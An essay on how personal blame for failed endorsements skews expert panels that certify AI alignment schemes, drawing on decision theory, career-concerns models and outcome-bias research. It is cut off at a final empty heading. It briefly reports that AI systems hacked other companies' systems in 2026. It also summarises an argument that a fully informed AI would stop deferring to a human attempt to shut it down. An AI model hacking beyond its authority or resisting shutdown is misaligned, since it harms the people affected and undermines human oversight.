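# How blame for failed endorsements affects expert judges of AI alignment solutions

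## What the judges decide and what each error costs

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers, or society at large, intend. Modern systems get their behaviour from an automated training process that sets billions of numerical weights, not from code written line by line, and developers understand only a little of what those weights do. Researchers have proposed many methods for aligning future systems, including systems more capable than any human, but they disagree about which, if any, would work.

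Several proposals would refer that disagreement to a panel of expert judges. The judges would examine a proposed method (a *scheme*) and either *endorse* it, meaning that they find it works, or *reject* it, meaning that they find nobody has shown it to work. If the panel as a whole endorses the scheme, it issues a *certificate*, which triggers an action such as a funder paying out a prize, a company deploying a system, or a government lifting a ban. The panel makes a *false endorsement* if it endorses a scheme that does not work, and a *false rejection* if it rejects one that would have worked. Both errors harm other people, but a judge can expect heavy blame for a false endorsement and almost none for a false rejection, because a rejected scheme normally goes unused and nobody finds out what it would have done. This difference in what a judge personally stands to lose is the *blame asymmetry*.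 Whether it makes judges too cautious depends on how cautious they should be, which in turn depends on how much each error harms everyone else.

### Why the verdict rests on judgement

Alignment researchers have not agreed on a test that would settle whether a proposed solution works. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain much of the reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which wants a long international halt to the most advanced AI development.) No one can say with certainty how a trained system would act in situations unlike its training, and they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Good results on a weak system therefore don't show how the same scheme would fare on a strong one.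 Finding out would require the very deployment that the judges have to rule on.

That leaves arguments and partial evidence, and the people best placed to weigh these have disagreed about them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, used to regard "iterated distillation and amplification" as a promising path to safe advanced AI. In it, a human answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI model, developers train a new model to reproduce the team's answers, and the cycle repeats with the new model as the helper. Capability grows with each round, and the hope is that the human's intentions carry over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought it would fail, and the two could not reconcile their views.

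In another case, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and several co-authors proposed an AI that stays uncertain about what people want and treats a person's attempt to shut it down as evidence that it should shut down. Yudkowsky and others think they have refuted this proposal by arguing that once the AI has learned all it can about human preferences from watching people, it has no further reason to defer to them. As far as anyone can tell, Russell does not think this argument refutes the proposal.

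Disputes like these tend to stall with the proposer saying the judge can't prove the scheme will fail, and the judge saying the proposer can't prove it will succeed. When the judge asks for more detail, the proposer answers that the detail has to wait until someone builds the system. The underlying disagreement is about whether advanced AI is dangerous by default, and hence about who carries the burden of proof. Defining rejection as "not shown to work" puts that burden on the proposer. This seems right when the downside is large, but it also means a judge can always find a respectable reason to reject a scheme.

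### Where a verdict would count

The most modest setting is a prize. In autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, briefly studied the idea of a heavily advertised contest for solutions to open problems in alignment. The author spent about sixteen hours on the study and called the result very preliminary. The study used an upper bound of around $1 billion for the prize, a placeholder figure from the funder Holden Karnofsky. Judging was one concern. Entrants need to know what a winning entry would look like, and they can't learn that from a standard such as "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work", a point the author credits to the alignment researcher Mark Xu. Outsiders might never enter, or might lose faith in the decisions.

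The study proposed setting problems closer to engineering, where an observer can tell whether a solution worked, rather than offering an enormous prize for theory. Successful prizes have often been for problems of this kind. Britain's Longitude rewards, for example, were for methods of finding a ship's position, which could be tested on a voyage. The examples that the study took from one funder's list include making image-recognition systems almost perfectly robust against inputs designed to fool them, which can be measured in a laboratory. Results like these are easier to judge, but they answer a different question. Experts would still have to judge whether robust image recognition helps to keep a far more capable system behaving as intended, and the study also expressed doubt that the field could yet agree on which questions mattered most.

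It also noted that a contest that never paid out would probably lose some reputation, in a field that was not yet firmly established. This gives the organisers, more than any judge, a reason to certify a solution.

Another idea that has circulated among alignment researchers is to choose judges who disagree with each other, by offering a grand prize for a solution to alignment that convinces both Yudkowsky and Christiano. A winning solution would have survived objections from two people who share few assumptions about the problem. But a thousand working researchers would have to trust two private judgements, with no way to see whether the pair had applied a fair standard. Asking the judges a narrower question would only partly help. "Eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even where humans cannot check, is much better specified than "alignment",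 but experts could still dispute whether anyone needs to solve it to avert a catastrophe.

The stakes are far higher in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports developing it. In a poll for the institute, 64% of Americans favoured waiting for this kind of scientific agreement (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*,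 2026). The institute's list of open letters later showed 134,015 signatures for the Statement. In March 2026 a broad coalition repeated both conditions in a further declaration (The News International, *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

The Statement doesn't specify who would establish the consensus, and it gives no figure for how broad it must be. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes a little further. It suggests lifting a halt once there is both "an established consensus" on the efficacy of alignment methods and a research field that has solved alignment-related problems successfully for years, but it leaves the exact terms open. Somebody would have to declare that a consensus existed, and it is hard to see how they could do this without asking experts to endorse a verdict by name.

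A permanent ban on superintelligence would not require judges to decide whether an alignment solution works. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a bill for such a ban in September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would still involve expert judges for advanced systems short of superintelligence, which would need approval before deployment from a federal agency advised by a board of AI experts. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

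### The quarrel over "until proven safe"

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, attacked the Statement on this point. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never exist. The condition, which he paraphrased as "until proven safe" (the Statement does not use the word "proven"), worried him because he could not see how research would continue under it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints much of the exchange.

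In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira's record of Ball's debate with the Future of Life Institute's president, Ball argued that someone has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence in a constrained setting to learn whether it is safe. Under a ban, only a specially licensed group could do that, giving it a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one, which Ball thought dangerous in itself. He also objected to the standard of proof. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as whether a turbine meets a given technical standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could write comparable statements for a technology as general as AI.

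Some replies defended the Statement. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can declare a shared aim first and work out how to achieve it later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised that the condition gave offence, because he had assumed its drafters meant it as a concession to people like Ball. The defenders disagreed about the standard itself. One respondent, Simeon, held that developers can prove safety before they build. thezvi thought nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that people would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most dangerous things. Tegmark, whose position was similar, wanted companies to quantify harms and benefits and persuade independent experts with no money at stake. His model was the nuclear reactor. He said its builder must show by calculation that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years.

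Acceptable risk is a much better standard than proof, and it answers Ball's complaint about proving a negative. It does less to answer his other complaint, that judges could not get the evidence without some of the building that the ban forbids. A sceptical reader commenting under thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions. The standard also needs a number for how much risk is acceptable.

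### The social threshold

The number comes from a short calculation, standard in decision theory. Let p be the probability that the scheme works, given everything the judges know. Let E be the social cost of a false endorsement, that is, how much worse off people are if the panel endorses a scheme that fails than if it had rejected that scheme. Let R be the social cost of a false rejection, meaning how much worse off people are if the panel rejects a working scheme than if it had endorsed it. Endorsing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × R. Endorsing is at least as good when

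(1 − p) × E ≤ p × R,

which rearranges to

p ≥ E / (E + R).

The right-hand side is the *social threshold*, which depends only on the ratio of E to R. Equivalently, the panel should endorse when the odds that the scheme works are at least E to R.

If a false endorsement does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, judges should endorse a scheme only when they think its probability of working is above 0.9. If it does 999 times as much harm, the threshold is 0.999. Suppose the judges think a scheme is 95% likely to work, and count the harm of a false rejection as 1. At 9 to 1, the expected harm is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 from endorsing and 0.95 from rejecting, so they should endorse. At 999 to 1, the expected harm from endorsing is 0.05 × 999 = 49.95, and the expected harm from rejecting is still 0.95, so they should reject the scheme even though they think it will probably work.

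The formula also shows why "proven safe", taken literally, is too strict a standard. Proof would mean p = 1, but the threshold reaches 1 only if E is infinite or R is zero. Much of Ball's case is that R is well above zero, because a ban forgoes scientific and medical progress and concentrates power in whoever holds the licence. Scher and colleagues support the halt but grant that it would forgo beneficial capabilities. They expect that leaders may one day have to weigh keeping the ban against the chance that a covert project builds superintelligence anyway. They also call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. If they would refuse a scheme with p = 0.9 whose failure meant extinction, they must think E is more than nine times R, and presumably they would put the ratio much higher.

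The harm from each error depends on what happens if the panel says no. If rival developers will build the system regardless, with a worse scheme or none, then endorsing a flawed scheme adds less harm than it seems to, and rejecting a good one adds more. Both effects lower the threshold for endorsement. This argument is legitimate, but every developer in a race has an interest in making it, so a panel would want evidence about the rivals before giving it much weight.

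How sure a panel should be also depends on what the certificate is for. A fund that pays for a bad scheme loses money and credibility, and may lead researchers to waste effort on it. A government that lifts a ban because of the same scheme may lose everything. A panel could therefore be right to award the prize at p = 0.95 and keep the ban on identical evidence, as long as nobody treats the prize as permission to build.

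Judges who accept the same E and R, and so use the same threshold, can still vote in opposite ways if they disagree enough about the facts. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at well under 1%, perhaps 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence above 90% if governments do not regulate. Ball also thought that the wording of the question would matter a great deal. He told Tegmark that he would expect none of the nine Supreme Court justices to say yes if they had to vote on whether a future model was likely to take over the world. He feared that a board of interest groups with a vague remit to consider harm might block a good model because it displaced jobs. Such a board would be adding harms to E that are unrelated to whether the scheme works.

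A low certification rate is therefore not evidence of a fault, since a good panel will endorse few schemes if few reach the social threshold. The fault is any gap between the social threshold and the *judge's threshold*, the probability above which endorsing serves the judge's own interest. Blame moves the judge's threshold without regard to E and R, so it can end up above or below the social threshold. Suppose a judge who fears for their reputation will not endorse a scheme below 0.98. If the social threshold is 0.9, this judge blocks schemes that people would be better off using. If it is 0.999, the same judge is too lax. With E = 999 and R = 1, endorsing at p = 0.98 has an expected loss of 19.98, while rejecting has an expected loss of only 0.98.

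### Four ways an endorsed scheme can fail

So far E has been a single number, but a scheme can fail in very different ways, and blame does not correspond to those differences. In the mildest case, a critic finds a hole in the argument after the panel has endorsed it but before anyone has relied on it. A scheme can also fail in the laboratory, when researchers apply it to a contained model and the model misbehaves. It can fail in use and do harm that people can repair. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems in summer 2026. Those incidents give an idea of the scale of such harm, though no panel had certified anything involved in them. Finally, a scheme's failure can cause a catastrophe that kills or disempowers everyone.

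Judges can be blamed only if people survive who can see that something went wrong and trace it to a decision. This is possible after the first three failures, because the certificate has names on it that colleagues, journalists or a legislative committee can read. After the catastrophe, nobody is left to hold an inquiry. Tegmark made the parallel point about companies when Ball proposed relying on the courts. According to Shapira's transcript, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case. He added that it also fails in disasters far less severe than extinction, since a pandemic that did a hundred trillion dollars of damage would bankrupt the company responsible and still leave most of the loss uncompensated.

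Their exchange was about firms, so applying it to judges is an inference, but the structure looks the same. An embarrassing laboratory result may destroy most of a judge's reputation, so a far more harmful error would add little to what the judge loses through blame. Judges also have real reasons for care that don't come from blame. They have a conscience, and they would die in the catastrophe with everyone else, though a judge's own life is only one of the billions at stake.

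Two invented schemes, both with R = 1, show how badly this can distort a verdict. The first has a 10% chance of failing, always in the laboratory, at a social cost of 2. The panel should endorse it, because its p of 0.9 is above its social threshold of 2/3. The second has a 1% chance of failing, always by catastrophe, at a social cost of 999. The panel should reject it, because its p of 0.99 is below its social threshold of 0.999. A judge who considered only blame would see a 10% chance of public embarrassment in the first scheme and none in the second, and so could well reject the first and endorse the second.

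## How blame raises the bar for a single judge

Economists have studied experts whose choice is much like that of a judge of alignment schemes. The expert can recommend a risky option, whose outcome everyone will see, or recommend caution, in which case nobody learns how the risky option would have turned out. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) calculates how sure such an expert has to be before recommending the risky option.

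In their model, a client always follows safe advice, but is more likely to follow risky advice when the expert has a better reputation. Reputation here is the probability that the public assigns to the expert being highly able. If the client takes the risk, everyone sees whether it succeeds, and the expert's reputation goes up or down. Safe advice does not change it. Endorsing a scheme corresponds to risky advice and rejecting one to safe advice, because normally only an endorsement leads to a visible test.

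The model belongs to the literature on *career concerns*, which studies how people change their decisions to look capable. Holmström did the foundational work. In 1990 Scharfstein and Stein applied the idea to managers who copy each other's investments. In 2006 Ottaviani and Sørensen studied experts whose only task is to report what they know. They showed that experts who want to look well informed usually can't be fully truthful, so their reports are less detailed than their knowledge. Lukyanov and Vlasova add a chance of implementation that depends on the expert's reputation, and derive a simple formula for the threshold.

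### The judge's threshold

As before, let p be the probability that the scheme works. Let s be what the judge gains when an endorsed scheme visibly succeeds, f what the judge loses when it visibly fails, and b any bonus that the organisers pay for a success. A judge who endorses can expect to gain p × (s + b) and to lose (1 − p) × f. A judge who rejects gains and loses nothing. Endorsing is therefore in the judge's own interest when

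p × (s + b) ≥ (1 − p) × f,

which rearranges to

p ≥ f / (s + b + f).

The right-hand side is the judge's threshold. It doesn't depend on the chance that anyone acts on the endorsement, because that chance multiplies the gain and the loss equally and cancels out. A second layer of approval above the judges would reduce the number of schemes that people use, but in this model it would not make the judges more or less willing to endorse.

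Suppose a failure hurts the judge nine times as much as a success helps, so that f = 9 and s = 1. With no bonus, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If f rises to 99, the threshold rises to 0.99. Adding a bonus of 10 for success then lowers it to 99/110, or 0.9.

Without a bonus, the threshold depends only on the ratio of f to s. A judge who cares ten times as much about reputation, so that f and s are both ten times as large, has the same threshold. A bonus of a given size lowers the threshold less when f and s are larger. If f = 990 and s = 10, a bonus of 10 gives a threshold of 990/1,010, or about 0.98. A bonus that suits the judges of a little-noticed prize could therefore be much too small for judges whose verdict might lift a ban.

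The formula has the same form as the social threshold, E / (E + R), and the two are equal when f / (s + b) equals E / R. When E is nine times R, the judge with f = 9 is as cautious as they should be, and the bonus of 10 corrects the excess caution of the judge with f = 99. When E is 999 times R, both judges are too lax even without a bonus, and paying one makes matters worse by lowering the second judge's threshold from 0.99 to 0.9.

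The bonus that aligns a judge with the social threshold is

b = f × R / E − s.

With f = 99 and s = 1, this gives a bonus of 10 at a ratio of 9 to 1. At 999 to 1 it gives a negative number, so any bonus would be a mistake. Organisers therefore can't set a bonus without first estimating how bad each error would be for everyone else. They also need a rough estimate of f, which isn't written in any contract.

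Judges usually care about the outcome as well as their reputations, and Lukyanov and Vlasova allow for this. The threshold then falls between the judge's private threshold and the social one. If the private threshold is 0.99, the social threshold is 0.9, and the judge weighs reputation and social harm equally, the resulting threshold is 0.945.

Organisers can correct a lax judge more easily than a timid one. If they form their own estimate of p, they can refuse to act on an endorsement when that estimate is below their own threshold, so the higher of the two thresholds applies. They can't lower the threshold this way, because they have no endorsement to act on when the judge rejects a scheme.

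A bonus is also an expensive way to lower the threshold. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) compares it with protecting the expert after a failure, for example by guaranteeing that they keep their job. With f = 99 and s = 1, organisers can lower the threshold to 0.9 either by paying the judge 10 after a success or by sparing them 90 of the 99 they would lose after a failure. If the judge is exactly 90% sure, each method costs the organisers 9 on average. But most judges who endorse are surer than the threshold requires. For a judge who is 97% sure, the bonus costs 9.7 on average and the protection only 2.7. In the paper's numerical example, protection was about 39% cheaper.

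Lukyanov and colleagues also find that an organisation paying to correct excess caution should never remove all of it. Projects right at the social threshold have almost no net value, so losing a few of them does less harm than paying to get them endorsed.

### Why a failure can cost so much more than a success earns

Even a perfectly fair public could produce a ratio of 99 to 1. If people expect 99% of endorsed schemes to work, they learn almost nothing about the judge from another success, but a lot from a failure.

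The ratio follows from a basic property of rational belief. Before an outcome is known, a rational observer can't expect it to raise or lower their opinion of the judge on average, because otherwise they should have changed their opinion already. If q is the share of endorsed schemes that the public expects to succeed, the possible gains and losses must balance:

q × s = (1 − q) × f, so f / s = q / (1 − q).

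At q = 0.99 the ratio is 99. This follows from Lukyanov and colleagues' model, though they don't put it this way. In their model, the value of a reputation is proportional to the public's confidence in the expert. With no bonus, the judge's threshold equals q, so the judge has to be as confident in this scheme as the public is in the average endorsed scheme.

A judge near the threshold is always less confident than the average endorser. In the numerical example from *Paying for Failure*, half of all experts are highly able, and the organisation wants them to recommend any project with at least a 50% chance of success. If they do, 62.5% of the recommended projects succeed. A success raises the public's belief that the expert is highly able from 0.50 to 0.56, and a failure lowers it to 0.40. An expert who is exactly 50% sure of a project can therefore expect that recommending it will lower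 this belief by 0.02 on average.

If experts respond by recommending only safer projects, the public comes to expect more successes, and a failure then hurts an expert even more relative to how much a success helps. The expert's personal stake in how the project turns out keeps the bar from rising all the way. With the stake that the paper assumes, the bar settles at about 0.525 instead of 0.5, a small distortion.

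But the result depends heavily on that stake. If the stake is a tenth as large and everything else stays the same, the bar can settle at about 0.66, in a setting where the evidence never makes anyone more than 75% sure. Experts then recommend about 17% of projects instead of 45%. This calculation extends the paper's example, which is itself only an illustration. As the stake shrinks to zero, so does the share of projects that experts recommend. The theory therefore comes closest to predicting that nobody certifies anything when judges care only about their reputations. Judges of alignment schemes presumably do care whether the schemes work, but how much they care relative to their careers is an open question.

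Judges might also endorse nothing because no judge has endorsed a scheme before. The public would then have no record to help it interpret a failed endorsement, and might assume that only an incompetent judge would have made one. That expectation could deter every judge, and without endorsements, nothing would correct it. Lukyanov and colleagues can't rule this out without a further assumption about what the public would believe. The first panel to judge an alignment scheme could easily start in this position.

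A weak point in the case for excess caution is that the experts in this model don't know how able they are. Lukyanov and colleagues cite work by Chen from 2015 showing that experts who do know can take too many risks, presumably because a bold recommendation shows confidence in their own judgement. Many people in alignment research have firm opinions about whose judgement is good, including their own, so it would be unwise to assume that every judge errs towards caution.

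### Eminent judges

The main result in *Reputational Conservatism* is that the threshold rises with the expert's standing. This holds under a condition that Lukyanov and Vlasova call *relative diagnosticity*. Write s′ and f′ for the rates at which s and f increase as standing rises, and t for the judge's threshold. The condition is

t × s′ ≤ (1 − t) × f′.

With no bonus, this reduces to s′ / s ≤ f′ / f. As standing rises, the loss from a failure must grow by at least as large a percentage as the gain from a success.

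Stated this way, the condition is very close to the conclusion, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of f to s. The theorem therefore can't establish whether eminent experts are more cautious. That depends on whether the condition holds for them, which Lukyanov and Vlasova leave for future work to test. They predict that eminent experts will recommend fewer risks, and that a larger share of the risks they recommend will pay off.

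Their explanation is that clients are more likely to act on an eminent expert's advice, which makes the expert's failures more visible. That can't fully explain the higher bar, because the chance that the client acts cancels out of the threshold. The public's expectations are a better explanation. If people expect 90% of an ordinary judge's endorsements to succeed and 99% of a famous judge's, the famous judge has more to lose from a failure and less to gain from a success, so the ratio of f to s is 99 for the famous judge and 9 for the ordinary one.

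The condition fails if success disproportionately benefits people who are already famous. Lukyanov and Vlasova construct a case in which the gain from a success grows faster with standing than the loss from a failure does, and the most eminent experts take the most risk. Something similar could happen in alignment, where a well-known researcher who endorsed the first scheme to work might get far more credit than an obscure colleague who also endorsed it.

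It can also fail for judges whose positions are secure. In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) considers an expert who keeps a paid post as long as the public's confidence stays above some level. An expert who is certain to keep the post, or certain to lose it, faces no reputational risk, and the risk is greatest somewhere in between. A professor close to retirement might therefore endorse more freely than a mid-career researcher waiting for a grant to be renewed, even if the professor is better known.

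Davies mainly studies another way experts protect themselves, which is to give advice that nobody can use to test them. His expert can say "take the action", or can name a condition under which to take it. Naming the condition makes the advice more accurate if the expert is competent, but it also lets people find out whether the expert is competent. In one of his examples, a quarter of experts are competent, naming the condition raises the chance of a correct action from 50% to 60%, and each gain in reputation is worth less to the expert than the one before. The expert then leaves the condition out once the value of the reputation at stake is more than about three times the value of getting the advice right. A judge afraid to reject a popular scheme could do something similar by endorsing it without naming the circumstances in which it should work.

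If relative diagnosticity holds, filling a panel with the most eminent judges makes it more cautious. That could be a drawback for a prize but an advantage for a decision to lift a ban, where an ordinary judge's threshold might be too low. The grand prize that has to convince both Yudkowsky and Christiano is an extreme case, since each is among the best-known people in the field and would be staking a reputation built over many years on somebody else's scheme. If f = 99 and s = 1 for such a judge, lowering their threshold to 0.9 would take a bonus of 10, while a less prominent judge with f = 9 and the same s would need no bonus.

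### Blame from people who know the outcome

A rational public judges an expert on what the expert could have known, but real people find this difficult. They show *outcome bias*, rating a decision by how it turned out even when they have all the information the decision-maker had.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the original experiments. In one, 20 students read about a physician who went ahead with a heart bypass that kills 8% of patients, and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the decision and the odds were the same.

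Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Most thought they should take the outcome into account, but even the 44 who thought they shouldn't gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

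These results alone don't show that blame makes judges too cautious. Neither experiment had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the gap could come from extra credit for success as much as from extra blame for failure. If outcome bias increased s and f in the same proportion, the judge's threshold would stay the same.

In a more telling comparison, Aiyer and colleagues told some participants that the patient, instead of the physician, had decided to operate. Participants rated the two almost equally after a success, 1.76 for the patient and 1.81 for the physician, but after a failure they gave the patient 0.90 and the physician only 0.45. People judged a failed decision more harshly when someone had made it for another person, and gave almost no extra credit when such a decision succeeded. If the same pattern held for judges of alignment schemes, who decide on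 behalf of everybody, it would raise f and leave s almost unchanged.

*Hindsight bias* affects estimates of probability. People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff established this in 1975 in experiments that Baron and Hershey describe. He gave people a description of a situation and asked them how likely various outcomes were. He told some of them what had happened and asked them to estimate the probability that people without this knowledge would give it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave, and they were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

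Suppose a judge correctly endorses a scheme at p = 0.95, above the social threshold of 0.9, and it fails. If investigators decide in hindsight that anyone could have seen a 30% chance of failure, they will conclude that the judge recklessly endorsed a scheme at p = 0.7. Hindsight may also reduce the credit for a success, since people will feel that the scheme was obviously going to work. The same bias would then raise the blame for failure (f) and lower the credit for success (s), and both changes raise the judge's threshold.

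People also show *omission bias*, judging harm more severely when someone causes it by acting than by failing to act. In a 313-person replication of a classic experiment, participants who read about harm through action rated it as more immoral than those who read about harm through inaction, by a little under half a standard deviation. They also held the person more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations.

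Rejecting a scheme is an act that the judge puts their name to, but it leaves things as they were, so people will probably see it as not acting. A judge who wrongly rejects a scheme could then escape some of the blame even if everyone found out about the mistake.

### When people use a rejected scheme anyway

Everything so far assumes that nobody finds out what a rejected scheme would have done. Sometimes people might find out, for instance if a developer outside the panel's authority uses it anyway. Lukyanov and Vlasova don't cover this possibility, but their formula is easy to extend to it.

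Let m be the probability that someone uses a rejected scheme and the result becomes public. If the scheme works, the judge who rejected it loses l. If it fails, the judge gains g for having been right. Rejecting is then worth m × ((1 − p) × g − p × l) to the judge, instead of zero. Leaving out the bonus, endorsing is in the judge's interest when

p × s − (1 − p) × f ≥ m × ((1 − p) × g − p × l),

which rearranges to

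p ≥ (f + mg) / (s + f + m(g + l)).

Now suppose people blame both errors equally and credit both kinds of correct verdict equally, with f = l = 99 and s = g = 1.

| Probability that a rejection gets tested (m) | Judge's threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The public in this example would punish a wrong rejection as hard as a wrong endorsement. The judge is still extremely cautious at m = 0 only because nobody ever discovers a wrong rejection. A one-in-ten chance of discovery lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90.

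Assuming equal blame is probably too optimistic, given omission bias. In another experiment by Baron and Hershey, 40 students rated people's choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. The students always learned how the riskier gamble had turned out, even when the person had turned it down. Ratings were 9.91 points higher when a gamble the person took went well rather than badly, and 5.03 points higher when a gamble the person turned down would have gone badly rather than well. So people do hold a missed opportunity against a decision-maker when they can see it, but only about half as strongly as a bad result. Baron and Hershey used gambles because, as they note, nobody in medicine usually knows what the other choice would have led to. Halving l and g to 49.5 and 0.5 raises the threshold at m = 0.1 from 0.90 to about 0.94.

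The extension also changes what a second layer of approval does. Once rejections can be tested, the chance that anyone acts on an endorsement no longer cancels out, and the threshold then depends on how that chance compares with m. If people act on only half of all endorsements and m is still 0.1, the threshold in the equal-blame example falls from 0.90 to about 0.83. People can check both kinds of error more evenly when a verdict has less effect on what they do, so judges whose word is final will get the most lopsided record.

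Testing every rejection would not automatically make judges as cautious as they should be. In the equal-blame example, it gives a threshold of 0.5. If a false endorsement does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the threshold should be 0.9. To reach that with every rejection tested, l would have to be about 10, roughly a tenth of f.

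## Why a panel can be more cautious than any of its members

The classic argument for using a panel instead of a single judge is the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members err independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows.

Members of a real panel may also want to avoid having voted for a disaster. Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2014) show in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* that a large enough panel can then end up rejecting almost everything, including schemes that any member would have endorsed if deciding alone.

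The main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. After Posicor, a drug for high blood pressure, caused more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out committee members who had voted for it. Members who had voted against it escaped scrutiny, although the committee as a whole had made the mistake.

### What a yes vote gains and risks

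In the model, judges vote at the same time, and the panel endorses a scheme if more than a set share of them vote yes. What each judge gets depends on the panel's decision, on whether the scheme works, and on the judge's own vote:

| What happens | Judge who voted yes | Judge who voted no |
|---|---|---|
| Panel rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Panel endorses, scheme works | W | W |
| Panel endorses, scheme fails | −(C + K) | −C |

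W and C are the judge's share of an outcome that affects everyone, and K is the blame that falls on the judge personally. If judges care about the two errors in proportion to their social costs, then C/W = E/R and the social threshold is C / (W + C).

A judge's vote affects W and C only when it is *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the panel's decision. But a yes vote exposes the judge to K whenever the panel endorses a scheme that fails, even if the panel would have endorsed it anyway. Voting yes is therefore worthwhile when

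W × P(pivotal and works) − C × P(pivotal and fails) ≥ K × P(panel endorses and scheme fails).

A simplified example, using numbers from the paper's illustrations, shows how panel size affects the two sides. Suppose the shared evidence (the methods and findings on which all the judges rely) favours a scheme. Such evidence is wrong 30% of the time, so the scheme has a 0.7 chance of working. Separately, each judge has a 70% chance of reading the evidence correctly, and votes yes if it looks favourable. Let W = 3, C = 4 and K = 1/3, with a simple majority deciding. The scheme's 0.7 chance of working is above the social threshold of 4/7, or about 0.57, so the panel ought to endorse it.

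A pivotal yes vote is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9. On a panel of five, the other four judges split evenly about 26% of the time, so the expected gain from voting yes is about 0.24. If the judge votes yes, the panel endorses 92% of the time, and the expected blame is 1/3 × 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.09, so voting yes is clearly worthwhile.

On a panel of 25, the other 24 split evenly only 2% of the time. The expected gain drops to about 0.02, while the expected blame is 0.10. Each judge still wants the panel to endorse the scheme, but would now prefer that the others vote for it. Midjord and colleagues compare this to paying for a public good, where everyone benefits if enough people contribute but each person would rather leave it to somebody else.

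Judges in the example know that the shared evidence is favourable. In the full model, they also have to allow for the possibility that they misread it, which makes a yes vote less attractive.

### How a panel magnifies blame

The voting condition can be rearranged to look like the single judge's threshold. Take all the cases in which the panel endorses a scheme with a given judge's support, and let d be the share of them in which that judge's vote was pivotal. In the simplified example, voting yes is worthwhile when

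p ≥ (C + K/d) / (W + C + K/d).

Sitting on a panel therefore has the same effect as multiplying the blame by 1/d. A judge who decides alone has d = 1 and a threshold of 0.59, just above the social threshold of 0.57. With five judges who all vote according to their reading of the evidence, d is about 0.29 and the threshold is 0.63. With 25 judges, d is about 0.02, so blame counts for 50 times as much as for a judge deciding alone, and the threshold is 0.87.

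When the threshold rises above 0.7, only some of the judges switch to voting no. As they do, the votes get closer and each remaining yes is more likely to be pivotal. Voting settles into an equilibrium, where no judge would gain by voting differently. The next table extends the example to show how often the panel then endorses this scheme, which it should always endorse.

| Judges | If all vote as they read the evidence | With K = 1/3 | With K = 2 |
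|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 84% | 30% |
| 11 | 92% | 92% | 10% |
| 25 | 98% | 85% | 1% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 64% | under 0.1% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 8% | under 0.1% |

With little blame, adding judges helps at first because a majority is less likely than one person to misread the evidence. Beyond about 11 judges, the shrinking influence of each vote outweighs this benefit. Midjord and colleagues find the same rise and fall in the full model. With K = 2, a single judge would still endorse the scheme whenever the evidence looked favourable, but a panel of five such judges endorses it less than a third of the time.

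The problem persists with better judges. If each of the five reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time, they agree so often that one vote rarely decides the outcome. With K = 1/3, the expected gain from voting yes falls to 0.04, below the expected blame of 0.10, so they start to hold back. The harm is small in this case, since the panel still endorses the scheme about 97% of the time instead of 99%.

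There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone votes no whatever the evidence, because a single yes achieves nothing if nobody else votes yes.

### Why it matters that the judges share their evidence

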